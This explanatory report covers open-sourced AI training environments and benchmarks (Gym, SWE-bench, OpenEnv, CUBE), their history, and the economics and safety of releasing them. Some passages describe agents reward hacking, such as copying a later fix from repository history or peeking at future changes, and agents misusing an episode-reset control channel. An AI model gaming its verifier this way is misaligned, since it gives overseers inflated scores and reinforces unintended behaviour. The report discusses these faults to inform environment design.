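# Open-sourcing AI training platforms and benchmarks: effects on progress measurement, competition and safety

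## Training platforms, benchmarks and what it means to open them

An AI agent is a system that takes a sequence of actions to complete a task, such as playing a game, booking a flight on a website or repairing a program. Developers train and test agents in environments, which are software that gives the agent a task, responds to its actions and scores the result. The usual training method is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the agent learns by trial and error as an algorithm adjusts it to earn more of a numerical reward. A training platform is a collection of environments with a common interface, plus the tools for training agents in them. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare systems. Since 2016, DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and other large firms have repeatedly given such software away.

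These releases raise questions about measurement, competition and safety. Scores on a public benchmark may no longer track ability once every developer can practise on the same tasks. A free platform may help newcomers catch up, or it may mostly benefit the firm that released it. Releasing an environment lets outside researchers find faults in it, but also lets anyone use it to train more capable agents, and possibly worse-behaved ones.

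### The reinforcement-learning loop

OpenAI's Gym, a software library from 2016, reduced the interaction between agent and environment to two commands, which Brockman, Cheung and colleagues describe in *OpenAI Gym* (2016). The *reset* command puts the environment into a starting state and returns an observation, which is whatever the agent can see, such as the pixels of a game screen. The agent then chooses an action. The *step* command carries out that action and returns a new observation, a reward and a signal showing whether the episode has ended. These last two steps repeat until the episode ends. The RL algorithm tries to maximise the expected total reward per episode.

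Theorists describe this as a partially observable Markov decision process. The environment has a state *s*, and the agent may see only part of it. *Reset* draws a starting state from a distribution μ and returns an observation of it. When the agent takes action *a*, *step* draws the next state *s′* from T(*s*, *a*), which encodes how the environment works. It then draws an observation from O(*s′*) and computes the reward *r* = R(*s*, *a*, *s′*). *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski et al., 2024) gives this correspondence for Gym's maintained successor, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as the standard interface for many RL environments. The agent normally receives only the number *r*, but a person with the source code can read the function R.

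Small choices in the interface change what an agent learns. Gymnasium has separate signals for termination, when the task has finished in success or failure, and truncation, when time has run out. The learning algorithm counts all future reward as zero after a termination but estimates it after a truncation. Towers and colleagues give the example of a racing car. If the episode terminates at the finish line, the agent can cross it on course for a crash without losing reward, whereas truncating the episode there gives the agent a reason to keep the car under control.

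Gym specified the environment but not the agent, so that researchers could use any learning algorithm. Its designers also promised a new version number whenever an environment changed (CartPole-v0 would become CartPole-v1), because results from before and after a change are not comparable. The Farama Foundation (2022), the nonprofit that maintains Gymnasium, likewise says that research is reproducible only if everyone uses exactly the same version of an environment.

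### A coding task from start to finish

Agents built on language models now work through the same loop, for example on coding tasks. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark built from the public history of 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers host and discuss code. Each task contains a snapshot of the repository (the project's complete set of files) from before a developer fixed something, the text of the bug report or feature request, and the tests that accompanied the fix. The agent gets the snapshot and the text and must produce a patch (a set of edits). The team started with about 90,000 proposed changes and kept 2,294, in part by requiring each human fix to make at least one failing test pass. The average snapshot has 438,000 lines of code, and the average human fix adds or removes about 33.

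Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the example of a login bug that lets a user in when the password field is empty. Two hidden tests check that the program refuses an empty password and a missing one. They fail on the snapshot and pass after a correct fix. Other, older tests check that whatever worked before still works, so a patch that locked out every user would pass the two new tests but fail the older ones. SWE-bench runs a median of 51 of these older tests per task. The verifier is the part of an environment that runs these checks and produces the score.

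OpenEnv, which Meta and the model-hosting company Hugging Face launched in 2025, keeps *reset* and *step* and adds a *state* command for inspecting an episode. According to Hugging Face's *Concepts*, the environment usually runs as a server, often in a container (an isolated package of software with its own files and libraries), and the agent connects to it over a network. The isolation helps limit the damage a language model can do, by accident or otherwise, when it writes and runs code.

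The login task would go roughly as follows in the sandbox that Hugging Face's *Coding Tools Environment* describes. *Reset* creates a fresh sandbox and runs the commands that install the repository, and the model receives the bug report. The model sends a request to search the files for the word "password", which the environment receives as a *step*, and the environment returns the matching lines and no reward. Further steps open a file, edit it and try the program out. When the model submits its solution, the environment runs the hidden tests, and the final *step* returns a reward of 1 or 0 and the end signal. A model that never submits eventually reaches a limit on turns. Prime Intellect set this limit at 200 for *INTELLECT-3* (2025), a language model it trained partly on tasks of this type.

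Hugging Face's *MCP Tools in OpenEnv Environments* describes two separate channels. The training program calls *reset* and *step*, and so controls timing, rewards and when episodes end, while the model sees only its tools, such as search and edit. Environment builders cannot name a tool "reset". An agent with access to that command could restart an episode that was going badly. For live services, Hugging Face's *Simulation vs Production Mode* tells operators to block agents from the control channel at the network level, because the software leaves that channel running.

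The harness is the software between the model and the environment that supplies the model's tools, memory and instructions. Anthropic points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together, so two laboratories that run the same tasks with different harnesses have not run quite the same test. Usage varies, and NVIDIA's *NeMo Gym*, for example, counts the harness as part of the environment.

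### One package, used to measure or to train

Suppose a model attempts the login task eight times and passes twice. A benchmark only records the 25 percent pass rate, while a training run uses the same eight results to change the model. Several RL methods for language models compare attempts at the same task, and the simplest version subtracts the average reward from the reward for each attempt. If a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, each passing attempt gets 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and each failing attempt gets 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the choices in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failing attempts less likely. If all eight attempts pass, or all fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from them. This helps explain why Barber and Denain, who gathered views from 18 people in the industry for the research group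 Epoch AI, found demand for tasks that models solve some of the time.

A coding task has the same repository, bug report and tests whether it is used for training or evaluation. Prime Intellect, which runs a public hub for environments, calls RL environments and agent evaluations "basically the same thing (dataset + harness + scoring rules)". The catalogue in Hugging Face's *Environments* includes a wrapper that gives Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the same interface as OpenEnv's training environments. *SWE-Factory* (2025) presents an open pipeline that turns GitHub issues into both training data and benchmarks.

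An experiment by Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, shows how much the package can teach. They built 2,438 tasks in the SWE-bench format from 11 other repositories, had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempt them, and kept 491 attempts that passed the tests. They then trained an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and train further) to imitate those attempts. Its score rose from 7.0 to 20.6 percent on SWE-bench Verified, which *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) describes as a human-curated subset of 500 tasks with cleaner problem statements. This was imitation rather than full RL, but the tests still decided which behaviour the model learned from. (Confusingly, Pan and colleagues use "verifier" for something else, a second model that they trained to predict whether an attempt will succeed.)

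They chose separate repositories to avoid contamination, the presence of test tasks or their answers in a model's training data. Jimenez and colleagues had likewise drawn their training examples from 37 projects outside the benchmark. Neither step rules out that the underlying model had already been trained on the relevant fixes from GitHub. Jimenez and colleagues checked for this by comparing performance on tasks from before and after 2023, and found little difference for most models. But the models in that comparison solved fewer than 5 percent of the tasks, so a difference would have been hard to detect.

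SWE-bench hides a task's tests from the agent during an attempt, but the agent's developer can download them. With a held-out test, the owner keeps even the tasks from developers, so that nobody can train or tune a system on them. Gym had no hidden test set, and in 2016 Brockman and colleagues asked users to publish code and write-ups so that others could judge whether an algorithm had merely been fitted to the public problems. OpenEnv lets an environment label its tasks as training or test material, but the label doesn't stop developers from training on test tasks. In the example from Hugging Face's *The Task API*, the instruction *reset(split="test", index=12)* loads a test problem, and a developer can issue the same instruction from a training program.

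Verifiers also make mistakes. An agent can earn a high score in a way the environment's designer did not intend, which is called reward hacking. On the login task, an agent might search the repository's version history for the later change that contains the fix and copy it. Barber and Denain point to a case of a model looking at future changes on SWE-bench Verified. Reward hacking inflates benchmark scores, and it does more harm in training because the algorithm reinforces whatever led to the reward. Verifiers can also reject sound solutions. Anthropic mentions an audit of Terminal-Bench which found that this can happen when a task asks for a script without naming a file path but the tests assume a particular one.

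### The layers a developer can open

A firm that "open-sources" an environment may be releasing any of seven things.

| Layer | In the login task | What an outsider gains |
|---|---|---|
| Interface code | The *reset* and *step* commands and the software that relays them | A way to connect any model and to build compatible environments, but no tasks |
| Tasks | The repository snapshot and the bug report | Material to study and practise on, without a means of scoring |
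| Verifier | The hidden tests | Automatic scoring, and the chance to look for loopholes |
| Answers | The developer's original fix | Proof that the task is solvable, and an example for a model to imitate |
| Execution infrastructure | Containers with the program installed, and machines to run them | The ability to run many attempts without rebuilding each project |
| Training code | The program that turns rewards into parameter changes | The means to improve a model, given enough computing power |
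| Trained weights | The parameters of a model that has practised on such tasks | The resulting ability, without the cost of the training |

Developers sometimes release some layers without the others. The training portion of SWE-bench had about 19,000 tasks with answers but no containers to run them in and no success signal. Pan and colleagues note that this made it useful only for imitation. They released 64,689 tasks in that raw form. Making 2,438 of them executable took about 200 hours of human work and 10,000 hours of processor time, and the finished containers fill 6 terabytes. This work has since become much cheaper. *SWE-Factory* reports building working tasks from 269 of 671 GitHub issues at an average of 4.5 cents each, although the other 60 percent yielded nothing usable.

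Training in an environment can be expensive even if the environment was cheap to build. *INTELLECT-3* relied on a hosted service with more than 20,000 ready-made containers, and publishing an environment's code does not give outsiders access to such a service. Barber and Denain cite an estimate from Mechanize, a company that builds environments, of about $2,400 in computing costs per task during RL training. At that rate, a run over all of SWE-Gym would cost nearly $6 million. The estimate probably reflects how large laboratories train, and a small group would train a smaller model for fewer steps, but Pan and colleagues also named their computing budget as the main reason they stopped at 491 attempts. An outsider with the first six layers may therefore still be unable to reproduce the seventh. Releasing trained weights spares others this cost, and Pan and colleagues released theirs, along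 with records of the agents' attempts.

Openness also varies within a layer. Bhutani notes in *OpenEnv* that OpenEnv's code carries the BSD 3-Clause licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell it if they keep the copyright notice and do not use the authors' names as an endorsement. Other licences forbid commercial use. A developer can also keep an environment on its own server and give outsiders access over the network. Outsiders can then send actions and receive observations and rewards, which is enough to train a model, but they cannot read the tests, and the owner can withdraw access at any time. The owner of a held-out test shares even less, running other people's models on private tasks and publishing only the scores. Companies that build environments commercially sell them either to one laboratory exclusively or to several at once, so several leading developers may have an environment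 that is never made public.

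## Ten years of open platforms: adoption, neglect and research speed

When Microsoft and OpenAI opened their environments in 2016, both said they wanted AI research to move faster. Their reasoning comes from speech recognition and machine translation, where American funders began to organise research around shared tests in the 1980s.

### Why a shared task might speed up research

In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), the Stanford statistician Donoho attributes AI's rapid progress in the preceding decade to researchers sharing data, sharing code that others can rerun, and competing on public challenges with leaderboards. Donoho thinks these practices mattered more than any particular algorithm, and that other fields would also speed up if they adopted all three.

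Applied to training platforms, the argument is that if every group works on the same task with the same scoring rule, researchers can compare results, see which methods work better and drop the weaker ones. If the leading groups published their code, others could run it within minutes and try to improve on it. Newcomers could download the environment instead of spending months building one.

Machine translation research once suffered because nobody could compare its results. In a 2017 article, Donoho describes how J. R. Pierce of Bell Labs reviewed the field for the US government in the 1960s. Pierce found it prone to "glamor and deceit", meaning that impressive theories were standing in for programs that could translate. His verdict all but ended American funding for decades. The field recovered after a team at IBM made measurable progress using Canadian government records in English and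 French. By the late 1980s DARPA, the US military's research agency, had adopted the new approach.

Liberman (2016), in *From Human Language Technology to Human Language Science*, calls this arrangement a "common task". Donoho's 2017 article lists its ingredients as public training data, a set of competitors, and a referee who runs each entry on test data the competitors have never seen. DARPA chose NIST, the US standards institute, as the referee. A team whose program performed poorly would get a poor score, however appealing its theory.

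Liberman, a linguist who has worked with such tasks for decades, summarised the results in a rule of thumb that Donoho repeats. Error rates fall by a fixed percentage each year towards a floor that depends on the task and the quality of the data. One way to write this is

e(t) = f + (e₀ − f)(1 − p)ᵗ,

where e₀ is the error rate at the start, f is the floor, p is the yearly rate of improvement and t is the number of years. With a starting error of 25 percent, a floor of 5 percent and p = 0.1, the error would reach 15 percent after about six and a half years. Most of the progress came from small steps, and a gain of one percent could be a reason to open champagne. Steps that small would be invisible if each group tested on its own data, which is perhaps the best argument for a common test.

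A steady decline in error rates doesn't show what caused it, though. Computers also improved fairly steadily over the same decades, and faster machines would have lowered error rates even if each laboratory had worked alone.

According to an abstract for a 2011 conference talk on the website of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2011), DARPA's shared evaluations began as a guard against fraud, but their most important effects may have been lower barriers to entry and faster communication between researchers. Liberman (2018), in *Language resources, intelligence, and community*, also stresses the research communities that formed around common tasks, across organisations and countries. Those communities met frequently to describe and discuss their progress, which a download alone cannot provide.

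### ImageNet and Atari

The ImageNet challenge, a contest in classifying photographs, is the best-known example of comparison revealing a better method. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won by a clear margin. Researchers and companies then moved to deep learning, the family of methods AlexNet belonged to, and spent billions of dollars on hiring and computing.

Researchers later showed that other designs, which were easier to explain and needed much less computing power, could have produced the same jump in accuracy. Donoho argues that if somebody had entered one of them in 2012, the money and attention might have gone there instead, with similar progress. He offers this as evidence that the contest mattered more than the winner. But if he is right, a contest can also commit a field to whichever good method arrives first, and its results are only informative about the methods that somebody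 entered. A winning method may also go unused, as happened with the Netflix Prize. Netflix paid $1 million for the best predictions of its customers' film choices but, as Donoho notes in his 2017 article, never used the winning algorithm.

RL had its own shared task in the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari 2600 games with an interface for learning algorithms. OpenAI's *Retro Contest* announcement (2018) describes it as "a major driver of RL research for the last five years". DeepMind used it extensively, and in early 2015 presented an algorithm that had learned to play Atari games by trial and error, without being given any game's aim.

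Atari researchers adopted only part of DARPA's method. They all used the same games and scoring, but no referee withheld material for testing. OpenAI complained in 2018 that RL researchers typically tested an algorithm in the environment where they had trained it, which favoured algorithms that were good at memorising. Researchers could therefore compare scores, but a higher score did not necessarily mean that a method would work elsewhere.

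### The releases of 2016

By 2016 several laboratories thought flat Atari games were too simple and had built richer worlds for their own use. Microsoft, which had bought the block-building game Minecraft in 2014, adapted it so that AI programs could play it. According to Scientific American's *Tech Giants Open Virtual Worlds to Bevy of AI Programs*, Microsoft first shared this version, called Malmo, with a small group of outsiders, then released it to everyone in July 2016 to speed up progress in AI. By December, Katja Hofmann, who led the Malmo team, knew of a handful of laboratories using it and guessed that the true number was around 100.

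DeepMind followed on 3 December with DeepMind Lab, a three-dimensional world in which a floating agent collects fruit, finds its way through mazes and plays laser tag. Beattie, Leibo and colleagues (2016) explain in *DeepMind Lab* that earlier attempts at realistic worlds had stalled because of the engineering they required. They got around this by building on the engine of an existing open-source game, Quake III Arena. The release therefore fits the claim that sharing code spares others the work of rebuilding it, since DeepMind itself benefited from code that someone else had shared.

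DeepMind also hoped to benefit from outside contributions. In the company's announcement, *Open-sourcing DeepMind Lab* (Beattie, Leibo and colleagues, 2016), the developers write that they have "only barely scratched the surface" of what the platform allows and hope that outsiders will help to shape it. Users could add their own levels through GitHub. According to the Scientific American article, reprinted from Nature, the company also hoped that other researchers would help to make the environments harder for the algorithms.

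OpenAI, which had already released Gym that year, published Universe two days after DeepMind Lab came out. The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo said in the same article that an agent that had learned to navigate one maze was lost if the maze's colour changed. Universe was meant to address this weakness by giving agents hundreds of different games and websites to practise on, from which they might learn something more general. Microsoft was working to make Malmo available through Universe, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that "having a community platform will accelerate everyone".

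The companies also had commercial reasons for these releases, but they publicly argued that the releases would speed up research. The later history of the platforms is a partial test of that claim.

### Universe fails, and Gym goes untended

Universe could turn almost any program into an environment. It ran the program in a container and connected the agent through remote-desktop software, so the agent saw the screen's pixels and used a keyboard and mouse, as a person would. OpenAI didn't need access to the program's source code. According to *Universe*, OpenAI's documentation for the software, it launched with more than 1,000 environments, a few hundred of which had a reward signal.

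By April 2018 OpenAI was replacing Universe. The company had not been able to get good results, which it blamed on environments that ran asynchronously, could run only in real time, and often failed because they read the game's state from the screen.

These faults had nothing to do with how many people used the platform. DeepMind Lab pauses after each observation until the agent has chosen an action, but a Universe game kept running while the agent computed and while messages crossed the network. OpenAI warned in its documentation that an agent could not take "thinking breaks". A delay could turn a well-timed jump into a fall, and the learning algorithm would then make that jump less likely in future.

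Running in real time also made training slow. Universe limited agents to 60 frames a second by default, so a million frames took about four hours and forty minutes. Beattie and colleagues measured nearly 1,000 frames a second for DeepMind Lab at a low resolution with a modest graphics card, or about 17 minutes for a million frames. Their test agent pressed buttons at random, so a learning agent would take longer. Universe users could run many copies of a game at once, but they needed more machines. Agents also received false rewards whenever Universe's software misread a score on the screen.

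Outsiders could not easily fix any of this. OpenAI asked the community to help add games, but at launch it had published source code only for the part that ran alongside the agent. The games came as finished containers, and OpenAI said it would later release their source code and the tools for adding new ones.

Its successor, Gym Retro, was much narrower. It started with 30 Sega Genesis games and 62 Atari games, and it followed the design of the Arcade Learning Environment. OpenAI launched it with a contest that brought back the hidden test. Contestants could train on anything, including a set of levels from the Sonic the Hedgehog games, but OpenAI scored their algorithms on new levels made for the contest. Each algorithm had a million time steps on each new level, or about 18 hours of play. In OpenAI's trials, practice on the training levels nearly doubled the test score of PPO, a standard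 algorithm. People who had practised for two hours and then played each test level for one hour still did far better.

Universe included a set of small browser tasks called World of Bits, which outlasted the platform. In 2022, the Farama Foundation was maintaining an expanded version called MiniWoB++.

Gym, by contrast, succeeded, but OpenAI lost interest in it. By October 2022, according to the Farama Foundation, users had installed it more than 43 million times, more than 32,000 GitHub projects depended on it, and over 4,500 academic works had cited it. Yet OpenAI had put few resources into Gym after the first release, and by late 2020 nobody was maintaining it. When OpenAI handed control to volunteers in early 2021, the software often failed to install correctly.

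The volunteers had come together to build PettingZoo, a counterpart of Gym for environments with several agents. They rewrote parts of Gym's interface, fixed serious bugs throughout the code and wrote its first full documentation website. By their account, more development was done on Gym in the following year and a half than in the five years after its release. In October 2022 they set up the Farama Foundation and moved the work to Gymnasium, a copy of the library that a project could adopt by changing one line of code. Farama had done all this without paid staff and was asking for donations so that its main developers could work full time.

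The years of neglect probably slowed research, although nobody has measured by how much. A student whose installation fails loses the time that the shared platform was supposed to save. Individual laboratories could have repaired their own copies, but they would have given up the shared version that keeps results comparable. That is why Farama wanted such software to have a neutral owner. Thousands of projects had come to depend on the platform OpenAI released, and the company had not promised to maintain it.

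### OpenEnv and the search for a neutral owner

Meta and Hugging Face launched OpenEnv in October 2025. It has much the same purpose as Gym, but is for agents built on language models. Hugging Face acknowledges that Gymnasium "heavily inspired" OpenEnv's interface. *Building the Open Agent Ecosystem Together* (2025), Hugging Face's launch announcement, describes a hub where developers can share environments, try them out by hand and let a model attempt the tasks before a full training run. The two companies published the specification as version 0.1 and asked for comments. They also expected people to use the hub to reproduce published methods, such as the Code World Model from Meta's research group FAIR.

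Control of the project widened within eight months. Hugging Face's *The Open Source Community is backing OpenEnv for Agentic RL* (2026), published in June, announced a coordinating committee of nine organisations, including Meta's PyTorch team, Nvidia, Prime Intellect and the data company Mercor. The stated reason was that a common interface would last only if it was "owned by all the major stakeholders". Hugging Face also said open developers were at a disadvantage because leading laboratories train a model to work with their own harness. Users of open models combine any model with any harness, so somebody has to make them work together.

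The committee narrowed the project at the same time. OpenEnv would standardise how developers publish, run and connect to environments, and leave rewards and training methods to other libraries. This made it easier for competing companies to agree, since none had to give up its own way of scoring or training.

It also limits how far the standard can make results comparable, since two laboratories can both use OpenEnv and get scores that mean different things. OpenEnv's maintainers give some examples in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026). In a calendar environment built by the company Turing, agents succeeded about 90 percent of the time when the task named the exact calendar and about 40 percent when it described the calendar in ordinary language, although both versions use the same commands. In another project, a model learned to paint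 watercolours by writing code. Whenever the rendering software timed out, the environment returned a reward of zero, as if the painting had been bad. The developer, Sergio Paniego, had to find this fault and exclude the affected attempts from training.

Microsoft and the company RadixArk later joined the committee, bringing it to eleven members, according to OpenEnv's documentation. Around version 0.4.1, the documentation still listed the software as experimental and included a warning about bugs. On 22 October 2026, almost a year after OpenEnv's launch, the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced that it was taking in the project. The foundation started in December 2025 with three projects and now hosts ten, including the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. Ben Burtenshaw of Hugging Face explained the move by saying that "democratizing AI requires a fully open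 stack" and that RL environments are a fundamental part of that stack.

OpenEnv came under neutral governance in one year, while Gym took six. This protects OpenEnv if a single company loses interest. It does not guarantee that anyone will pay for maintenance, as Farama's appeal for donations shows, and a committee of eleven companies may find it harder to change an interface than one owner would.

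### Too many environments, too few connections

Newcomers in 2026 could download many environments, but each came with its own conventions. In *CUBE*, Lacoste, Gontier and colleagues (2026) counted more than 300 benchmarks for agents in March and expected the number to double by the end of the year. They describe an "integration tax", in which a researcher testing an agent on five benchmarks often has to write separate connecting software for each, and start again when switching to another evaluation platform.

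The benchmarks differ in the infrastructure they need. WebArena, which tests agents on copies of websites such as Reddit, runs one set of sites for all its tasks. OSWorld gives each agent a complete desktop operating system and more than 20 gigabytes of memory. GAIA contains questions about the live internet and requires users to build their own search tools. Lacoste and colleagues think that many good benchmarks remain almost unknown because they are hard to set up, and that the effort limits which laboratories can test widely.

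Developers of several platforms had tried to solve this, each with their own interface. Connecting six platforms to all 300 benchmarks could take up to 1,800 connectors. With one shared standard, each benchmark and each platform would need only one connector, or 306 in all. CUBE is a proposal for such a standard. It combines Gym's commands with the Model Context Protocol, so that an agent can keep working during a slow web search, which Gym's original *step* command does not allow. Every benchmark must also include a few sample tasks and a scripted agent that is certain to solve them, so that users can check the installation without paying for a language model.

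Lacoste and colleagues discuss several objections to their proposal. One is that the market might settle on a winning platform by itself. They doubt it, because the platforms are already specialising in different kinds of work, and because platforms without a common interface compete on the size of their catalogues. Another is that converters between the existing formats would be a lighter solution, but somebody would have to write and maintain them. Researchers could also agree on a small set of good benchmarks and ignore the rest. Lacoste and colleagues reply that developers would tune their agents to those benchmarks, and that such sets tend to become less representative of real-world performance as a field advances. That worry is fair, but it is in tension with the acceleration argument, which depends on many groups working on the same task. Testing on hundreds of benchmarks gives a broader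 picture of an agent, but it also divides researchers among more tasks, so fewer results are directly comparable.

Another problem, which Lacoste and colleagues acknowledge, is that platforms have little reason to support a new standard until many benchmarks do, and benchmark authors have little reason to support it until platforms do. In March CUBE covered nine benchmarks, compared with more than 30 environments in OpenEnv, more than 40 in NVIDIA's NeMo Gym and over 250 benchmarks in AgentBeats, a platform from Berkeley. The team planned to build connectors to OpenEnv and NeMo Gym so that the first CUBE benchmarks would have users from the start.

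In July 2026, Prime Intellect did the integration work itself. Its *Scaling Agentic RL* announced about 365,000 tasks available through one interface, of which some 198,000 concern software engineering, 137,600 web search and 28,600 the command line. The company collected the tasks from 23 existing sets, most of them from universities and other companies, and made them run with a single command on its own paid infrastructure.

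It also checked several of the software engineering sets, running each task's tests with and without the original developer's fix. For some sets it repeated failed runs up to ten times to separate unreliable tests from broken ones.

| Task set | Tasks before checks | Tasks after checks | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-rebench V2 | 32,079 | 6,275 | 80% |
| Multi-SWE (training tasks) | 4,703 | 2,232 | 53% |
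| Scale-SWE | 20,181 | 17,202 | 15% |
| SWE-Lego (real issues) | 4,432 | 4,323 | 2% |
| R2E-Gym | 4,578 | 4,522 | 1% |

SWE-rebench V2 lost so many tasks partly because the containers for whole programming languages were broken. The advertised total of 365,000 tasks still counts the unfiltered versions of SWE-rebench V2 and Multi-SWE, so it includes roughly 28,000 tasks that Prime Intellect's own checks removed.

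The release is good evidence for one part of the acceleration argument. Before July, each group that wanted to train on these sets had to find the broken tasks itself or unknowingly train on them. Prime Intellect now publishes the list of excluded tasks and the tools that produced it. Its example configuration trains a mid-sized open-weight model on the Scale-SWE tasks in two days on six servers. A well-funded university group could afford this, but the cost is still substantial.

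### What adoption figures can show

Gym's 43 million installations don't measure how much it sped up research. They average more than 1,300 for each of the 32,000 projects that depended on Gym, which suggests that much of the total came from automated systems reinstalling the library on every test run. The total also includes failed installations. The numbers of GitHub projects and citations are better signs of use, but a student exercise adds as much to them as a new algorithm.

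Popularity can also drive adoption. In *From Pixels to Digital Agents*, Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to analyse 2,183 papers on RL environments and selected more than 200 milestone environments for closer study. They remark that researchers often choose an environment because it is popular rather than because it suits their question. An early lead then grows, because papers are easier to compare when they use the same environment. This makes results comparable, as the acceleration argument requires, but it also makes a platform's share of the field a poor guide to its quality.

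In their survey, Luo and colleagues argue that increasingly complex environments, as well as better methods, have driven the progress of RL. They trace a path from simple physical simulations to tasks in language and software, and find that the field has split into one branch built around large language models and another built around specialised domains. A publication record is good evidence of such a shift but weaker evidence of what caused the progress. They divide the history into four periods at the points where RL made major advances, which will to some extent make environments and breakthroughs seem to move together. New abilities may also have prompted the harder environments, since researchers have little reason to build a benchmark of web tasks until agents can read.

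Computing power also grew during these years. Donoho puts the world's computing capacity in 2023 at perhaps 10,000 times what it was when smartphones arrived, with a further thousandfold gain from graphics chips and the software built around them. These are rough guesses, but even a small part of that growth would let researchers train agents they could not have trained before. Donoho also mentions thousands of highly paid hires and billions of dollars in investment. Algorithms improved too, and open platforms may have helped, but some of that work happened elsewhere. He writes that progress "seems notably slower" in fields that lack one of his three habits. But the fields that run public challenges are also the ones in which a computer can score the answers, and those would probably have been easier to automate anyway.

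DeepMind Lab shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of openness. Beattie and colleagues list three lines of research that had used the platform, including a widely used method for training many copies of an agent in parallel. DeepMind did all of this work before it released the platform. The work shows that a good environment helps the people who have it, which is a reason to expect benefits from sharing, but the results can't be attributed to the release.

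How much Gym accelerated research depends on what researchers would have done without it, which cannot be observed. The Arcade Learning Environment was already in wide use, and DeepMind Lab had its own `reset` and `step` commands. Another interface might have become the standard a year or two later, much as Donoho imagines another method taking the place of deep learning. Gym's contribution would then be the difference between Gym and that alternative, which could be much smaller than its installation count suggests. Towers and colleagues write that a lack of standardisation slows down RL research. Few people who have tried to reproduce an RL result would disagree, but the paper presents this claim as the motivation for Gymnasium rather than as a measured result.

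A better test would compare similar research areas that gained an open platform at different times, to see whether methods spread faster or error rates fell more steeply after each release. Without such a test, the evidence for time saved is much stronger than the evidence for faster progress overall. Saving time may not speed up progress when something other than software is the bottleneck, as computing power was for Pan and colleagues.

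## Models of why firms release platforms and how release changes a race

The companies that opened their platforms in 2016 said that sharing would speed up AI research, and they assumed that faster research was good. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks separately whether openness makes AI develop faster and whether faster development is desirable. He uses "openness" to mean releasing source code and platforms promptly, and publishing freely about algorithms and scientific ideas.

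### Bostrom's two questions

Software costs almost nothing to copy, so a release lets more people use what already exists. Bostrom expected this effect to be positive but small, because so much AI research was already public. Over a longer period, openness may also reduce investment in research, because a firm earns less from discoveries it cannot keep to itself.

Bostrom gives several reasons why firms might keep investing in research even if they share their work. By doing original research, a firm builds absorptive capacity, the ability to understand and use others' discoveries. It also gets a head start, since copying an idea takes time and effort. Openness helps with recruitment, because able young researchers want to publish work that future employers will see. The firm may also own a complementary asset, something that becomes more valuable as the idea spreads. For example, a software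 company might give away a program and sell technical support for it. The 2016 version of Bostrom's paper adds that openness lets managers compare their laboratory's research with outside standards, a benefit similar to the one a firm gets from releasing a benchmark.

He concludes that a firm that chose to be more open would probably speed up AI progress a little, especially if it shared theoretical work. The effect of a law or social norm that pushed every firm towards openness is harder to predict, because it would also reduce the profits that pay for research. DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta chose to release their platforms, so his conclusion about voluntary openness applies to them.

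On the second question, Bostrom thought faster progress would probably be good in the near term, mainly for its economic benefits. He worried more about the long term, when developers might build systems far more capable than people, because faster progress would leave less time to work out how to make those systems do what their designers intended. He considered this effect fairly weak, though, since a little more openness would change the speed of progress only modestly.

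His larger concern was a tighter race. If everyone has the same algorithms and code, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them will be close to the front. Suppose a safety mechanism takes six months to build and test after the rest of the system is finished. A developer with a two-year lead could add it and still be first, but one with a two-month lead would have to give up first place, perhaps to a less careful competitor. The same problem arises if the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one.

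Bostrom also thought openness could help, because outsiders may notice dangers that a developer's staff have explained away, and firms that expect to share the benefits whoever wins have less reason to rush. He favoured openness about safety methods and goals, and was warier of openness about code and science.

### Giving software away to sell something else

*Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) reviews research on why firms open their software and reports that the usual explanation is to attract users to related products the firm sells. Such products are complements, meaning that a cheaper or better supply of one raises demand for the other. Training environments and AI chips are complements, for example, because an agent may attempt each task many times and every attempt uses computing power.

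Suppose a release raises customers' spending on chips by an amount *X*. A chip maker has a share *s* of the market, keeps a fraction *m* of its sales as profit, and pays a cost *C* for the release, including any sales it gives up. The release pays if

*s* × *m* × *X* > *C*.

Suppose a chip supplier spends $20 million on a set of environments and releases it, which raises total spending on chips by $100 million. If half of sales are profit, a supplier with 80 percent of the market would earn an extra $40 million, for a net gain of $20 million, while one with 10 percent would earn $5 million and lose $15 million overall. Releasing environments therefore suits dominant suppliers, and smaller ones benefit from the release without paying for it.

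Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, fits this description. In Interconnects' *Why Nvidia builds open models with Bryan Catanzaro*, an interview recorded in January 2026, Catanzaro, a vice president at the company, calls its open Nemotron models "a business decision". Nvidia builds them partly to learn which chips to design. The best design depends on details such as the precision of the numbers in a neural network, and customers who have paid for expensive experiments on these questions don't share the results. This is Bostrom's absorptive capacity, but it doesn't explain why Nvidia releases the models, since the company could learn the same things and keep them private. Nvidia releases them because it sells to almost everyone in the industry, so it has a chance to grow whenever more people build with AI.

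Kari Briski, another Nvidia vice president, expects that if Nvidia is the best development platform, "people are going to choose us, choose our platform, choose our GPU", as Gizmodo reports in *Nvidia Wants to Be Your Open Source Model Provider*. (A GPU is the type of chip that most AI developers use.) The benefit can take years to appear. Catanzaro was a graduate student at Berkeley in 2006 when Nvidia's chief scientist came to promote CUDA, the company's new software for programming its chips. Catanzaro rewrote a small piece of his machine-learning code in about fifteen minutes, and it ran some 200 times faster. He credits this early outreach with helping to make AlexNet possible six years later.

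Nvidia has extended the strategy to environments. In December 2025 it released training environments and datasets from NeMo Gym together with its Nemotron 3 models. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Nvidia had used these tools to train the models.

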